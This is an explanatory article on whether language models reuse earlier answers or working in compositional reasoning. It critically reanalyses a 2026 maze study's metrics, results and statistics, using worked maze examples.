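# Compositional reasoning in language models: whether earlier answers are reused to solve a later question

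## What it means to reuse an earlier answer

Compositional reasoning means answering a question by combining the answers to simpler ones. Suppose that on a map of a park, the kiosk is nearer the gate than the fountain is, and the fountain is nearer the gate than the oak is. Someone who knows both facts can conclude that the kiosk is nearer the gate than the oak is without looking at the map again. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may well get all three comparisons right, but that doesn't establish how it reached the last one. It may have combined the other two, gone back to the map, or done neither.

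The kiosk–fountain and fountain–oak comparisons are component questions, which are simpler questions whose answers or working could help with a later one. The kiosk–oak comparison is the composed question, which is meant to build on them. Its answer is also entailed, meaning that it follows logically from the component answers. Concluding that A is above C because A is above B and B is above C is called transitive inference. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists pigeons, rats and monkeys among the animals that can do it.

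The two component answers don't entail the answer to every related question. For example, they don't settle whether the fountain is nearer to the oak than to the gate. A model may still have measured the distance from the fountain to the gate while answering them, which would give it one of the two distances it needs. An entailed answer can also be false. A model that gets both component questions backwards and reasons correctly from its answers will get the composed question backwards too.

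### Five routes to the same answer

Suppose the path from the gate is 40 metres to the kiosk, 60 to the fountain and 90 to the oak, and a model correctly answers that the kiosk is nearer than the oak. At least five processes could have produced that answer.

A model reuses earlier answers when it takes them as input for a later question. If it has already answered that the kiosk comes before the fountain and the fountain comes before the oak, it can conclude that the kiosk comes before the oak without using the map or any numbers.

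Reuse of working means using something the model worked out while reaching those verdicts, here the distances. A model that has already worked out 40, 60 and 90 only has to compare 40 with 90, without using the fountain or either verdict. Where the component questions call for measurement, this is arguably the more natural shortcut, and a test that looks only for answer reuse will miss it.

In fresh computation, the model works from the original material. It traces the paths to the kiosk and the oak on the map without using its earlier answers about either.

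Recall uses a fact or an order learned in training. Russin and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has compared a windmill with a toaster, yet everyone can tell at once which is larger. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found sizes and digits arranged by rank along a line inside a pretrained language model. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, explain that if each item has a single number for its rank, comparisons are transitive because the order of numbers is, so the model never has to combine one comparison with another. A model can't use recall to answer a question about an invented park, but it might be able to for a famous one.

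A model can also answer correctly by using a surface cue. In the two component answers, the kiosk is always nearer and the oak always farther, so guessing that each will keep its position gives the correct answer. Geerts and colleagues found something similar in small networks. They trained the networks on seven-item orders, showing every neighbouring pair in the prompt and asking only about neighbouring pairs. The networks learned to find the matching pair and copy its label. They failed on pairs further apart, except those that included an item from one end of the order. A three-item order has only one unseen pair, which is made up of the two end items. An order needs at least five items to have a non-adjacent pair that includes neither end item.

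The routes come apart when the earlier answers are wrong, absent or altered:

| Route | Earlier answers wrong | Earlier answers missing | Earlier answers changed by an experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reuse | The error carries over | The route closes; the model needs another | The composed answer changes to match |
| Reuse of working | The error carries over only if the working is wrong too | The route stays open while the working remains | No effect unless the working changes as well |
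| Fresh computation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Recall from training | No effect | No effect, even without the map | No effect |
| Surface cue | Depends on where the cue lies | Depends on where the cue lies | A "winner" cue flips with the answers; a cue in the map or the question does not |

Separating fresh computation from recall requires changing the map, because editing the earlier answers cannot distinguish the two. If the experimenter moves the oak to 20 metres from the gate and leaves the earlier text as it is, only fresh computation gives the new correct answer. Deleting the earlier answers is a weaker test than it looks, because a model that normally reuses them may work from the map instead and be just as accurate.

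Reversing only the kiosk–fountain answer does not determine a new answer to the later question. The fountain is then nearer than both the kiosk and the oak, but either of those two could be the nearer one, so even a model that reuses answers perfectly has no definite answer to give. The opposite conclusion follows only if both component answers are reversed. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a general remedy of choosing tasks where a fixed rule computes the final decision from the intermediate result, so that every edit has exactly one correct consequence.

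A composed answer may change with the edit even if the model did not combine its earlier answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed either "Yes" or "No" in a model's own earlier turn and then asked a different question about the same subject, for instance whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Only that word differed between the two conversations. Across 22 models and 3,600 question pairs, the word shifted the odds of a "Yes" to the next question, often but not always in the same direction. In the park example, all three correct answers are "yes", so a model that merely tends to repeat itself would appear to be reasoning. Asking whether the oak is nearer than the kiosk, where the correct answer is "no", removes that particular confusion.

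### What remains available from earlier questions

A language model produces text piece by piece. Each piece, a word or part of a word, has the name token. The model reads everything in its context (the instructions, the map, the questions and whatever it has written so far), produces one more token, adds it to the end and starts over. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

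S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

where S<sub>k</sub> is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare the situation to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board in between. An earlier answer is available for reuse, on this picture, because it is still on the board.

The network also computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers, at every position and in every layer as it processes the text. Attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs parts of its context, lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones. So the hidden states around the kiosk–fountain question could in principle contain a distance that was never written down but still helps with the kiosk–oak question. Software normally stores what attention needs from these states to save time, but Levy and colleagues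 point out that storing it adds no information, since the network would compute exactly the same numbers again from the same text.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little deliberate preparation of such states for later use in small models and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, a Google model, clues about upcoming words come mostly from features that the network needs for the current word anyway. Reuse does not require deliberate preparation, because a distance computed for one question can remain readable afterwards even if the network computed it only for that question.

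A model also doesn't necessarily use an earlier answer just because it is available. In *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?*, He, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of unrelated problems in one conversation. While processing a new problem, Qwen3-4B Instruct still directed about 39% of its attention in an early layer, and 13% in a middle one, to its own earlier responses. The earlier turns lowered that model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 47.5% to 34.4%. On a set of hard science questions, they raised the score of a related model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 63.6% to 75.3%.

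A model's earlier working may not be available for reuse. Many recent models write a long stretch of reasoning before each answer, and chat software often removes it from the conversation once the answer is given. If the three park questions arrive in separate turns, the "yes" stays in the conversation, but the 40 and 60 metres may be gone. If all three arrive in one prompt, everything the model writes remains available.

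### Why the written reasoning is not enough

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its answer, is some evidence of which route it took. For example, if it writes "we already know the kiosk is nearer than the fountain", it appears to be reusing an earlier answer. However, the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude reports a method it did not use. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two then combine. Asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A model can also use a step that it never writes down. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates an internal representation of Texas.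 When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from prompt to answer. Information can pass through the written reasoning, or it can bypass it, in which case the reasoning may look sensible but play no part in the result. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a written step affects the answer. They took correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, made one step wrong, removed everything after it and let the model continue. On grade-school word problems, which the model mostly solves, it gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, usually continuing as though the false step were not there. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it gave a wrong answer 40.9% of the time.

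The park questions are easy, and a model is least likely to depend on what it has written when a question is easy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A composed question that the model could answer immediately is therefore a poor test of reuse, even if its answer follows from the earlier ones.

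### Can it, does it, should it

Whether a model can compose is a question about ability. Russin and colleagues give a clear example, in which a model is told, out of order, that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, and must work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. The people are invented, so the model can't recall their relative heights, and a model that reliably solves such problems can chain comparisons. Many studies of ability look instead for cases where a model answers every part of a question correctly but gets the whole question wrong. The share of such cases is called the compositionality gap. Neither result shows whether a model uses its own earlier answers. In the Leo problem, for example, the comparisons are original material supplied by the user, not answers the model worked out earlier.

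Reuse is something a model does on a particular occasion, and a model that can chain comparisons may still measure everything again. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, told four models they could reuse earlier calculations about a maze, and three of them wrote out each answer as though the question stood alone. Better accuracy with earlier work in view does not prove reuse either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested four DeepSeek models on pairs of mathematics problems. Success on the second problem averaged 36.2% without the first in view, 57.2% with the answer to the first, and 58.3% with its reasoning as well. But the second problem did not depend on the first, so there was nothing in the earlier answer to build on, and the prompts also differed in their instructions.

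Whether a model should reuse its results depends on how much computation this saves and how likely it is to cause errors. Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, describe how people reuse past computation all the time, because most everyday computations take a lot of effort and memory takes little. But if a stored result is wrong, reusing it repeats the mistake. If a model gets each component question right 90% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 81% of the time. Measuring the kiosk against the oak afresh would probably be more accurate than that, since 40 and 90 metres are easier to tell apart than 40 and 60. In a large maze, where a new measurement means another long search, reuse could easily be the better choice.

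Longer chains make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure that retries each step until its result passes a check. If a result that passes is still wrong with probability at most α, and the procedure never runs out of attempts, then all N results in the chain are correct with probability at least (1 − α)<sup>N</sup>. With α at 1%, that guarantee is 98% for two steps and about 37% for a hundred. Allowing more attempts does not improve it, because only better answers or better checks lower α. The guarantee is a worst case, which assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake.

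There is evidence that some models do better by not reusing their earlier answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the history. Models that answered directly made more new mistakes when more of the earlier answers they could see were wrong, and larger models were no less prone to this. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed stable at the hundredth turn, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which Sinha and colleagues suggest may be why the errors did not spread. These models would score worse on a test that counts fresh computation as a failure.

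## Asking the same maze question twice

A simple way to look for reuse is to ask a model a question, ask it some others, and then repeat the first. The model doesn't have to combine anything, because the earlier and later answers are the same. Li and colleagues ran this test in an April 2026 study of mazes.

They used four models from 2025: Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. They are more useful for working out what a test like this can detect.

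### The mazes and the four questions

The mazes were square grids from 5×5 to 9×9 cells, with 50 of each size. Li and colleagues generated them with software that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. The program builds a maze in which exactly one route joins any two cells. It then opens each possible link between neighbouring cells with a fixed probability, here 20%. On a 5×5 grid this adds about three links to the original 24, and on a 9×9 grid about 13 to the original 80. The extra links create loops, so two cells may have several routes between them and a solver has to find the shortest.

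Each model received the maze as a text list of linked cells, such as (0,0)–(0,1). Li and colleagues chose this format because most of the models performed better with it. When they asked Gemini to reason step by step and then give a path through a 5×5 maze, it succeeded 86% of the time with the list and 34% with a grid drawn in characters.

The sample prompt asks whether cell (4,3) is closer to (0,3) than to (1,3), and tells the model to measure distance through the maze. The correct answer is "True", because the only route from (4,3) reaches (0,3) after 10 steps and (1,3) after 11. It goes up the right-hand edge, along the top, down through the middle and across to the left. All three cells are in the same row, and (1,3) is nearer in a straight line.

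The list of links in that sample is missing (2,0)–(2,1), which Ivanitskiy and colleagues include when they show the same maze. Without that link, no route connects (4,3) to either of the other cells. The omission is probably a slip in an illustration. The test mazes, unlike the sample, had their start and goal at opposite corners.

A single prompt contained all four questions. The second and third compared other cells in the same maze, and the fourth repeated the first. For each, the model had to write "True" or "False" and then an explanation. The prompt didn't suggest reusing earlier work, so a model that gave a full explanation for both the first and fourth questions was following its instructions.

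### Three ways of comparing the explanations

To see whether the fourth answer drew on the first, Li and colleagues compared the two explanations. Their first measure is semantic coverage:

SC = [1 + cos(emb(r<sub>0</sub>), emb(r<sub>1</sub>))] / 2

Here r<sub>0</sub> is the earlier explanation and r<sub>1</sub> the later one. The function emb turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Unrelated texts therefore score about 0.5, so the scores can suggest more similarity than there is.

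The formula comes from Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of measures for judging step-by-step reasoning. They used it to compare a model's reasoning with a reference solution, where similarity is a good sign. They treated repetition within a chain of reasoning as an error and penalised it with separate scores.

The second measure, ROUGE-L, takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of the texts. For the third, Li and colleagues gave both explanations to Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, and had it judge them with an "information reuse score" from 0 to 100.

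The table gives the lowest and highest average for each model across the five maze sizes.

| Model | Semantic coverage | ROUGE-L | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.91–0.96 | 0.57–0.85 | 90–97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93–0.98 | 0.52–0.89 | 82–93 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.36–0.40 | 85–88 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.81–0.86 | 0.08–0.27 | 87–88 |

The study's abstract puts semantic coverage at 96–99%, which is higher than most of these figures.

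Li and colleagues also read the answers. Both times, Gemini wrote out a breadth-first search, listing the cells one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it reached its target. GPT-5-mini gave the shortest path to each cell and compared the lengths both times. Claude's fourth answers were much shorter than its first. In them, Claude either repeated the distances it had already worked out, using phrases such as "From my previous analysis", or pointed out that the question was the same. DeepSeek's fourth answers contained little beyond the verdict.

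### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Suppose a model's first explanation is a 200-word search that ends with distances of 10 and 11, and its fourth explanation contains the same 200 words. The model may have run the search again and gone through the same steps, because the maze hasn't changed, or it may have copied the passage from its earlier text. Only copying would be reuse of working, but both would score very high on all three measures.

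If the fourth explanation is "As found above, it is 10 steps against 11: True," it appears to reuse earlier answers, but its ROUGE-L score will be low however closely it matches their wording. In its usual form, the score can't exceed twice the length of the shorter text divided by the combined length of both. For a 10-word text and a 200-word text, the ceiling is 20/210, or just under 0.10. DeepSeek's averages on the two largest mazes were 0.10 and 0.08. Scores that low may simply mean that the fourth answers were short, and a model that guessed would get them too.

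Li and colleagues seem to have noticed part of the problem. They introduce ROUGE-L as a way to find out whether a model reuses specific information, which suggests that a high score means reuse. When they discuss the results, however, they treat Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's high scores as a sign of recalculation and connect Claude's low scores with reuse. The second interpretation fits the models' answers better, but it comes from reading those answers, not from the scores.

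Semantic coverage mostly reflects the subject and format of a text. In the study's other distance task, explanations of three different questions scored 0.92–0.98. Claude and DeepSeek scored lower than that when the question was identical.

The judge's instructions have the same fault as ROUGE-L. The judge must score how much of the reasoning, calculations or spatial information in the first answer appears in the fourth, and give 100 only to an answer that contains all of the key information. A model that ignored its first answer and repeated the whole search would get full marks for "information reuse", and would probably score much higher than a model that cited its earlier result in one line.

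The judge doesn't seem to have followed even that rule. It gave DeepSeek an average of 88 on the 9×9 mazes, where the two explanations shared almost no wording. It may have counted a matching conclusion as the key information. All 20 of its averages are between 82 and 97. Gemini, which redid its searches, scored higher than Claude, which cited its earlier searches.

Two papers also give more general reasons to distrust a judge of this kind. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) found questionable reliability in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the judge used here. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judge models on several benchmarks, and some moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Even a judge with a good record elsewhere would need checking against a sample of hand-labelled maze answers.

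### Comparing the verdicts

The true-or-false verdicts are more informative than the explanations. This table gives the percentage of correct answers when the question came first and when it came fourth.

| Model | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 94 → 98 | 88 → 98 | 78 → 92 | 76 → 84 | 70 → 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 → 100 | 94 → 94 | 92 → 90 | 82 → 60 | 70 → 42 |
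| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 50 → 50 | 60 → 60 | 32 → 32 | 52 → 52 | 50 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50 → 84 | 52 → 84 | 68 → 74 | 50 → 80 | 48 → 70 |

Claude's two scores are equal at each of the five maze sizes. Overall, it was right on 122 of 250 mazes both times, about what coin tosses would give. If every answer were an independent draw, two scores out of 50 would match exactly about 8% of the time, and all five pairs would match roughly once in 300,000 attempts.

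Claude probably copied its earlier answers, because its explanations refer to its earlier analysis. If so, it carried over 34 wrong verdicts out of 50 on the 7×7 mazes. However, it could also have produced the same pattern without copying, by going through the same faulty process twice.

DeepSeek's accuracy on the 5×5 mazes, by contrast, rose from 50% to 84% when the same question was repeated about the same maze. At least 17 of its 50 verdicts there must have changed, and at least 62 of 250 over all sizes, so it can't have been copying its first verdict every time. It also doesn't seem to have improved steadily through the prompt. Averaged over all sizes, it scored 54% on the first question, 56% on the second, 51% on the third and 78% on the fourth, which repeated the first.

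The answer format may explain this, because a model that has to give its verdict first chooses "True" or "False" before writing any of the search that could justify the choice. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes the failure of one prompting method to this order, although the method otherwise helped models reason. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) found that models answered the same question inconsistently depending on whether they gave the answer or the reasoning first.

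DeepSeek's first verdict may therefore have been little better than a guess, while the explanation after it worked out the distances properly. Those distances would have been in its context by the fourth question, so it only had to read off the result. In that case, DeepSeek reused its working but not its earlier answer. This would also explain why its fourth explanations were very short, which looked like a lack of reasoning. The transcripts could settle this. If this account is right, the distances in the first explanation should support the fourth verdict, even where they contradict the first verdict.

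The study's path-finding task gives this account some support. DeepSeek found a path through a 5×5 maze 14% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 74% of the time when the prompt told it to write out its reasoning first. Claude's success rate rose from 0% to 78% with the same change.

It is less clear why Claude didn't recover in the same way. Claude may have written explanations that defended its guesses. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites earlier work in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote plausible justifications for it. A later answer based on such an explanation would repeat the mistake.

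Another possible reason for DeepSeek's rise is that repetition itself helps. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the whole prompt twice and told them not to reason. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none, and DeepSeek V3 was one of the models that improved. Their explanation is that a model processes text from left to right, so when a map comes before the question, the model can use the question only when it processes the second copy of the map.

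That doesn't carry over well to the maze test, where the map appeared only once. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question, up to five times, and found no significant effect on any of their five models, including DeepSeek-V3. They tested reading comprehension, though, and spatial problems might behave differently. A more basic objection is that all four maze questions were in the prompt from the start, so the prompt had already included the repeated question twice when DeepSeek gave its first answer. By the fourth answer, the new material in its context was its own writing.

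### Do the models treat each question as independent?

Li and colleagues conclude that models treat repeated questions as independent and don't reuse what they have already computed. They shorten this to "No spatial memory" on *SpatialBench*, the study's website.

GPT-5-mini fits that description best. It wrote out its paths again, and on the 9×9 mazes its accuracy on the same question fell from 70% to 42%. Repeating its first verdicts would have kept it at 70%. Its scores on those mazes dropped with each question, from 70% to 54%, 44% and 42%, so something about the growing length of the reply may have caused the decline. For example, some replies may have ended before the last answers.

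Gemini's explanations also look like fresh searches, but it did better the second time at every maze size, going from 203 correct answers to 223 overall. Its scores on the two questions in between were also slightly higher than on the first, so the gain may have little to do with having seen the question before. The gain could also mean that Gemini used its first search to correct the second, since a model can write out every step again and still be guided by the version already in its context.

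The summary's claim of "no spatial memory" is wrong about Claude, at least as a general statement. Li and colleagues themselves describe Claude's references to its earlier analysis as explicit signs of reuse, and its matching scores also suggest reuse. The claim is probably wrong about DeepSeek too, since it did better on the fourth question than on the second or third, and a model that started from scratch should not have. The claim is a fair description of one of the other two models and possibly of the other.

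### What a maze-by-maze comparison would add

All of this relies on totals, which don't show whether each model gave the same verdict twice about the same maze, and that would be the most useful information. For example, Claude scored 50% both times on the 5×5 mazes. It could have got those scores by copying every verdict, which would make it right both times in 25 mazes and wrong both times in the other 25. It could also have got them by guessing afresh, in which case it probably changed its verdict in about half of the mazes.

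*Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) tested chatbots in separate sessions on questions from Japan's licensing examination for dietitians. The average scores were often similar from one session to the next, but the questions each chatbot got right changed.

Totals are sometimes enough to show that accuracy changed. DeepSeek got 25 of the 5×5 mazes right the first time and 42 the second. It missed only eight the second time, so at most eight answers went from right to wrong. If eight did, 25 went from wrong to right. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 200 tries, and any other split that fits the totals is even less likely. McNemar's test, which Leviathan and colleagues used to compare prompts item by item, relies on this reasoning. It can't detect copying, because accuracy stays the same both when a model copies every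 answer and when its answers go from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right.

Measuring copying requires a baseline for how often a model's verdicts match without it. The obvious way to get one is to ask the same question about the same maze in two separate conversations, so the model can't see its earlier answer. Its verdicts won't always match. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up in more than one conversation with Llama-3.1-Instruct and found that, for some of them, the model's behaviour depended on what had come before. If a model agreed with itself on 70% of mazes across separate conversations and 95% within one prompt, the 25-point difference would measure how much the earlier text influenced the later verdict.

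If the fourth question were reversed, as in the park example, a model that just repeats its earlier "True" would get it wrong. Whether (4,3) is closer to (1,3) than to (0,3) depends on the same two distances as before, so a model that reuses them can still answer correctly without another search. Changing the maze between the questions would distinguish reuse from fresh computation more directly. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent with images.

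## Combining two maze comparisons into a third

A model can do well on a repeated question by copying, without combining anything. Li and colleagues also ran a test meant to require combining, with two component questions and a composed question about the same maze. They kept the same models, maze format and maze sizes.

The questions are about five cells in a maze: M in the centre and the four corners. A is at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left, and D at the bottom right. All distances are measured along paths through the maze.

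1. Is A closer to M than to B?
2. Is D closer to M than to C?
3. Is B closer to C than to M?

Questions 1 and 2 are the component questions, and question 3 is the composed question. The models received all three in a single prompt and again had to write "True" or "False" before their reasoning. This time, Li and colleagues told them that solving one question might help with another and that "you may reuse intermediate reasoning and calculations". They describe this as encouragement, but it's closer to permission, because a model that worked everything out again would not have broken any instruction.

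### The scores and the explanations

Li and colleagues subtract the average accuracy on the two component questions from the accuracy on the composed question. In their view, a positive difference would suggest that the model reuses distances it has already computed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all maze sizes, with the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Composed question | Difference |
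|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.8 | 77.6 | 80.8 | +2.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.0 | 52.4 | 50.0 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 77.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 | −2.4 |

The paper describes the results for Gemini and Claude as slight improvements. It suggests that the longer context or a harder question may have caused the other two models' decline.

They also applied the same three text measures as before. Semantic coverage was high throughout, which is again uninformative. ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording, ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and from 0.59 to 0.99 for GPT-5-mini. The judge model's scores were far lower than in the repeated-question test. They ranged from 9 to 18 out of 100 for Gemini, 5 to 13 for Claude, 0 to 11 for DeepSeek and 0 to 23 for GPT-5-mini.

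Li and colleagues read the answers and found signs of reuse only in Gemini's. Some of its explanations contained phrases such as "already found in the previous calculation". The other three models treated each question as self-contained and never mentioned an earlier result. The judge's scores don't match this reading, because on the 5×5 mazes the judge gave GPT-5-mini 23 and Gemini 9.

On the composed question, Claude searched again and Gemini cited its earlier analysis, the reverse of what they did in the repeated-question test. Claude may have changed because a repeated question needs exactly the distances it has already worked out, while the composed question needs different ones.

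### Why the component answers don't settle the composed one

To answer the composed question, a model needs the distances from B to C and from B to M. The component questions involve four other distances: A to M, A to B, D to M and D to C. In the park example, by contrast, the kiosk and the oak had each already been compared with the fountain, and those two comparisons determined the answer to the third.

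Three small mazes show how much is missing. In the drawing, letters and circles are cells and lines are links. Cells without a line can be attached to a neighbour as dead ends without changing the distances below.

```
Maze I                 Maze II                Maze III

A---o---o   o   B      A   o---o---o---B      A   o   o   o   B
        |       |      |   |                  |               |
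o   o   o   o   o      o   o   o   o   o      o   o---o---o---o
        |       |      |   |                  |   |   |
o---o---M---o---o      o   o   M---o   o      o   o   M   o   o
|       |              |   |       |          |   |   |
o   o   o   o   o      o---o---o---o---o      o---o   o---o   o
|       |                  |           |              |   |
C   o   o---o---D      C---o   o   o   D      C---o---o   o---D
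```

| | A–M | A–B | D–M | D–C | B–C | B–M | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze I | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | True, True, False |
| Maze II | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | True, True, True |
| Maze III | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | True, True, False |

In Maze I, four separate corridors of four steps each lead from M to the corners. Any trip between two corners goes through M and takes eight steps. A is therefore closer to M than to B, D is closer to M than to C, and B is closer to M than to C.

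In Maze II, both component answers are still "True", but the composed answer changes. The eight-step route from B to C runs along the top and down the second column. The ten-step route from B to M follows the same path almost to the bottom, then turns right and doubles back. So a model could answer both component questions correctly, reason perfectly from those answers, and still have to guess whether B is closer to C or to M.

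Knowing the component distances isn't enough to answer the composed question either. Mazes II and III have the same four distances (8, 10, 4 and 6), but B is only four steps from M in Maze III, so the composed answer is "False" again. A model could get all four distances right and still be unable to distinguish the two mazes from them.

*SpatialBench* describes an intended shortcut in which the distance from B to C can potentially be derived from the distances A–M and D–M. Li and colleagues explain that paths between opposite corners often cross the central region. But A and D are the ends of the other diagonal, so combining the A–M and D–M routes gives a route from A to D. A route from B to C through the centre consists of B–M and M–C, and neither component question involves those distances.

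The reason given also makes it possible to answer without any of the earlier work. If the shortest route from B to C goes through the centre, M, then M must be closer to B than C is, because the model reaches M on the way to C. The composed answer is then "False", whatever the numbers are. It can be "True" only in mazes where the shortest route from B to C avoids M.

### What a model could still reuse

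The routes contain more information than the distances. Suppose a model has written out the cells on its way from A to B and from A to M. In a maze without loops, the two routes start out together, separate at some cell and never meet again. The only way from B to M is then back to the cell where they separated and on from there. This gives

BM = AB + AM − 2s

where s is the number of steps the two routes share at the start. In Maze II they share four steps, down the left side and across to the second column, so BM = 10 + 8 − 8 = 10. In Maze III they share seven of the eight steps to M, so BM = 10 + 8 − 14 = 4. The length of the shared stretch is what distinguishes the two mazes, and a model can read it off the routes but not off the distances.

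Finding the distance from B to C takes two more calculations of the same kind. In Maze II, the routes from D to M and from D to C share two steps, so CM = 4 + 6 − 4 = 6. The routes from M to B and from M to C share four steps, so BC = 10 + 6 − 8 = 8. The model can take everything it needs from its own work on the component questions, without using the map. This would be real composition, but it would reuse the model's working rather than its answers, because the calculations don't use the two "True" verdicts.

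The rule is exact only in a maze without loops, and probably just one or two of the study's 250 mazes have none. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) explains that the software starts with a loop-free maze and can then open any remaining wall. A 5×5 maze has 16 such walls. If each opens with a probability of 20%, all of them stay closed in 0.8<sup>16</sup> of cases, or about 3%. A 9×9 maze has 64 such walls, so the chance is less than one in a million.

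A single loop can be enough to make the old routes misleading. Suppose that in Maze II the cell directly above M is a dead end off the top corridor. Opening the wall between that cell and M creates a loop that shortens the route from B to M from ten steps to four. The shortest routes from A to M, A to B, D to M and D to C don't change. A model could therefore have all four routes correct in its notes, combine them without a mistake, and still wrongly conclude "True".

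In a maze with loops, the old routes still give an upper limit on the distance, since a known route of ten steps means that the distance is ten or less. That is sometimes enough to answer the question. C is four columns and four rows away from B on a 5×5 grid, so they are at least eight steps apart in any maze. If the old routes contain a way from B to M in fewer than eight steps, the answer must be "False", with or without loops. This is the case in mazes I and III. To be sure that the answer is "True", though, a model must go back to the map and rule out every shorter route to M.

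The working might contain distances as well as routes. A breadth-first search, which Gemini wrote out in the repeated-question test, records the distance from its starting cell to every cell it reaches. A model that searched outwards from M would probably have recorded the distance to B before it needed it, and that distance would be correct even in a maze with loops. But the obvious starting cell for question 1 is A, since one search from there gives both A–M and A–B. For question 2 it is D, and for the composed question it is B. A sensible solver would therefore run a separate search for each question, and its explanations would look like those of the models that Li and colleagues criticise for not reusing anything.

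That makes Gemini's remarks about earlier results interesting, but the quoted phrases don't identify which results it meant. It could have reused a distance to B or part of a route from an earlier search, or it could have used those phrases without relying on any earlier result. The transcripts would show whether the number it cites appears earlier.

Researchers can make the rule exact by using mazes without loops, where exactly one path connects any two cells. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a test of maze navigation, has 1,050 such mazes, from 3 to 30 open cells wide. A model with correct routes through one of these mazes would always have enough information to answer the composed question.

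### The differences are within the noise

Each model answered each question for 250 mazes, so the differences in the first table amount to very few answers. Gemini's +2.6 points equal six and a half answers, and Claude's +1.6 points equal four.

The standard error of a score says how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the test with new mazes. If every answer is independent of the others, the standard error of the difference is roughly

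√(1.5 × p(1 − p) / 250)

where p is the model's accuracy. The 1.5 is there because the composed score adds one full share of random variation and the average of two component scores adds half a share. The result is 3.1 points for Gemini and 3.9 for GPT-5-mini, with the other two in between. None of the four differences is as large as its own standard error. For Gemini, the usual 95% range goes from −3.5 to +8.7.

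The answers aren't really independent, since all three come from the same maze and the same reply. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing differences question by question when two models take the same test, and the same idea works for different questions about one maze. Score each answer 1 or 0, and for each maze subtract the average of the two component scores from the composed score. Calling the result d<sub>i</sub> for maze i, and its average d̄, the standard error over n mazes is

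√( Σ(d<sub>i</sub> − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

This is the paired formula in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), with mazes in place of test questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles related items similarly, by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

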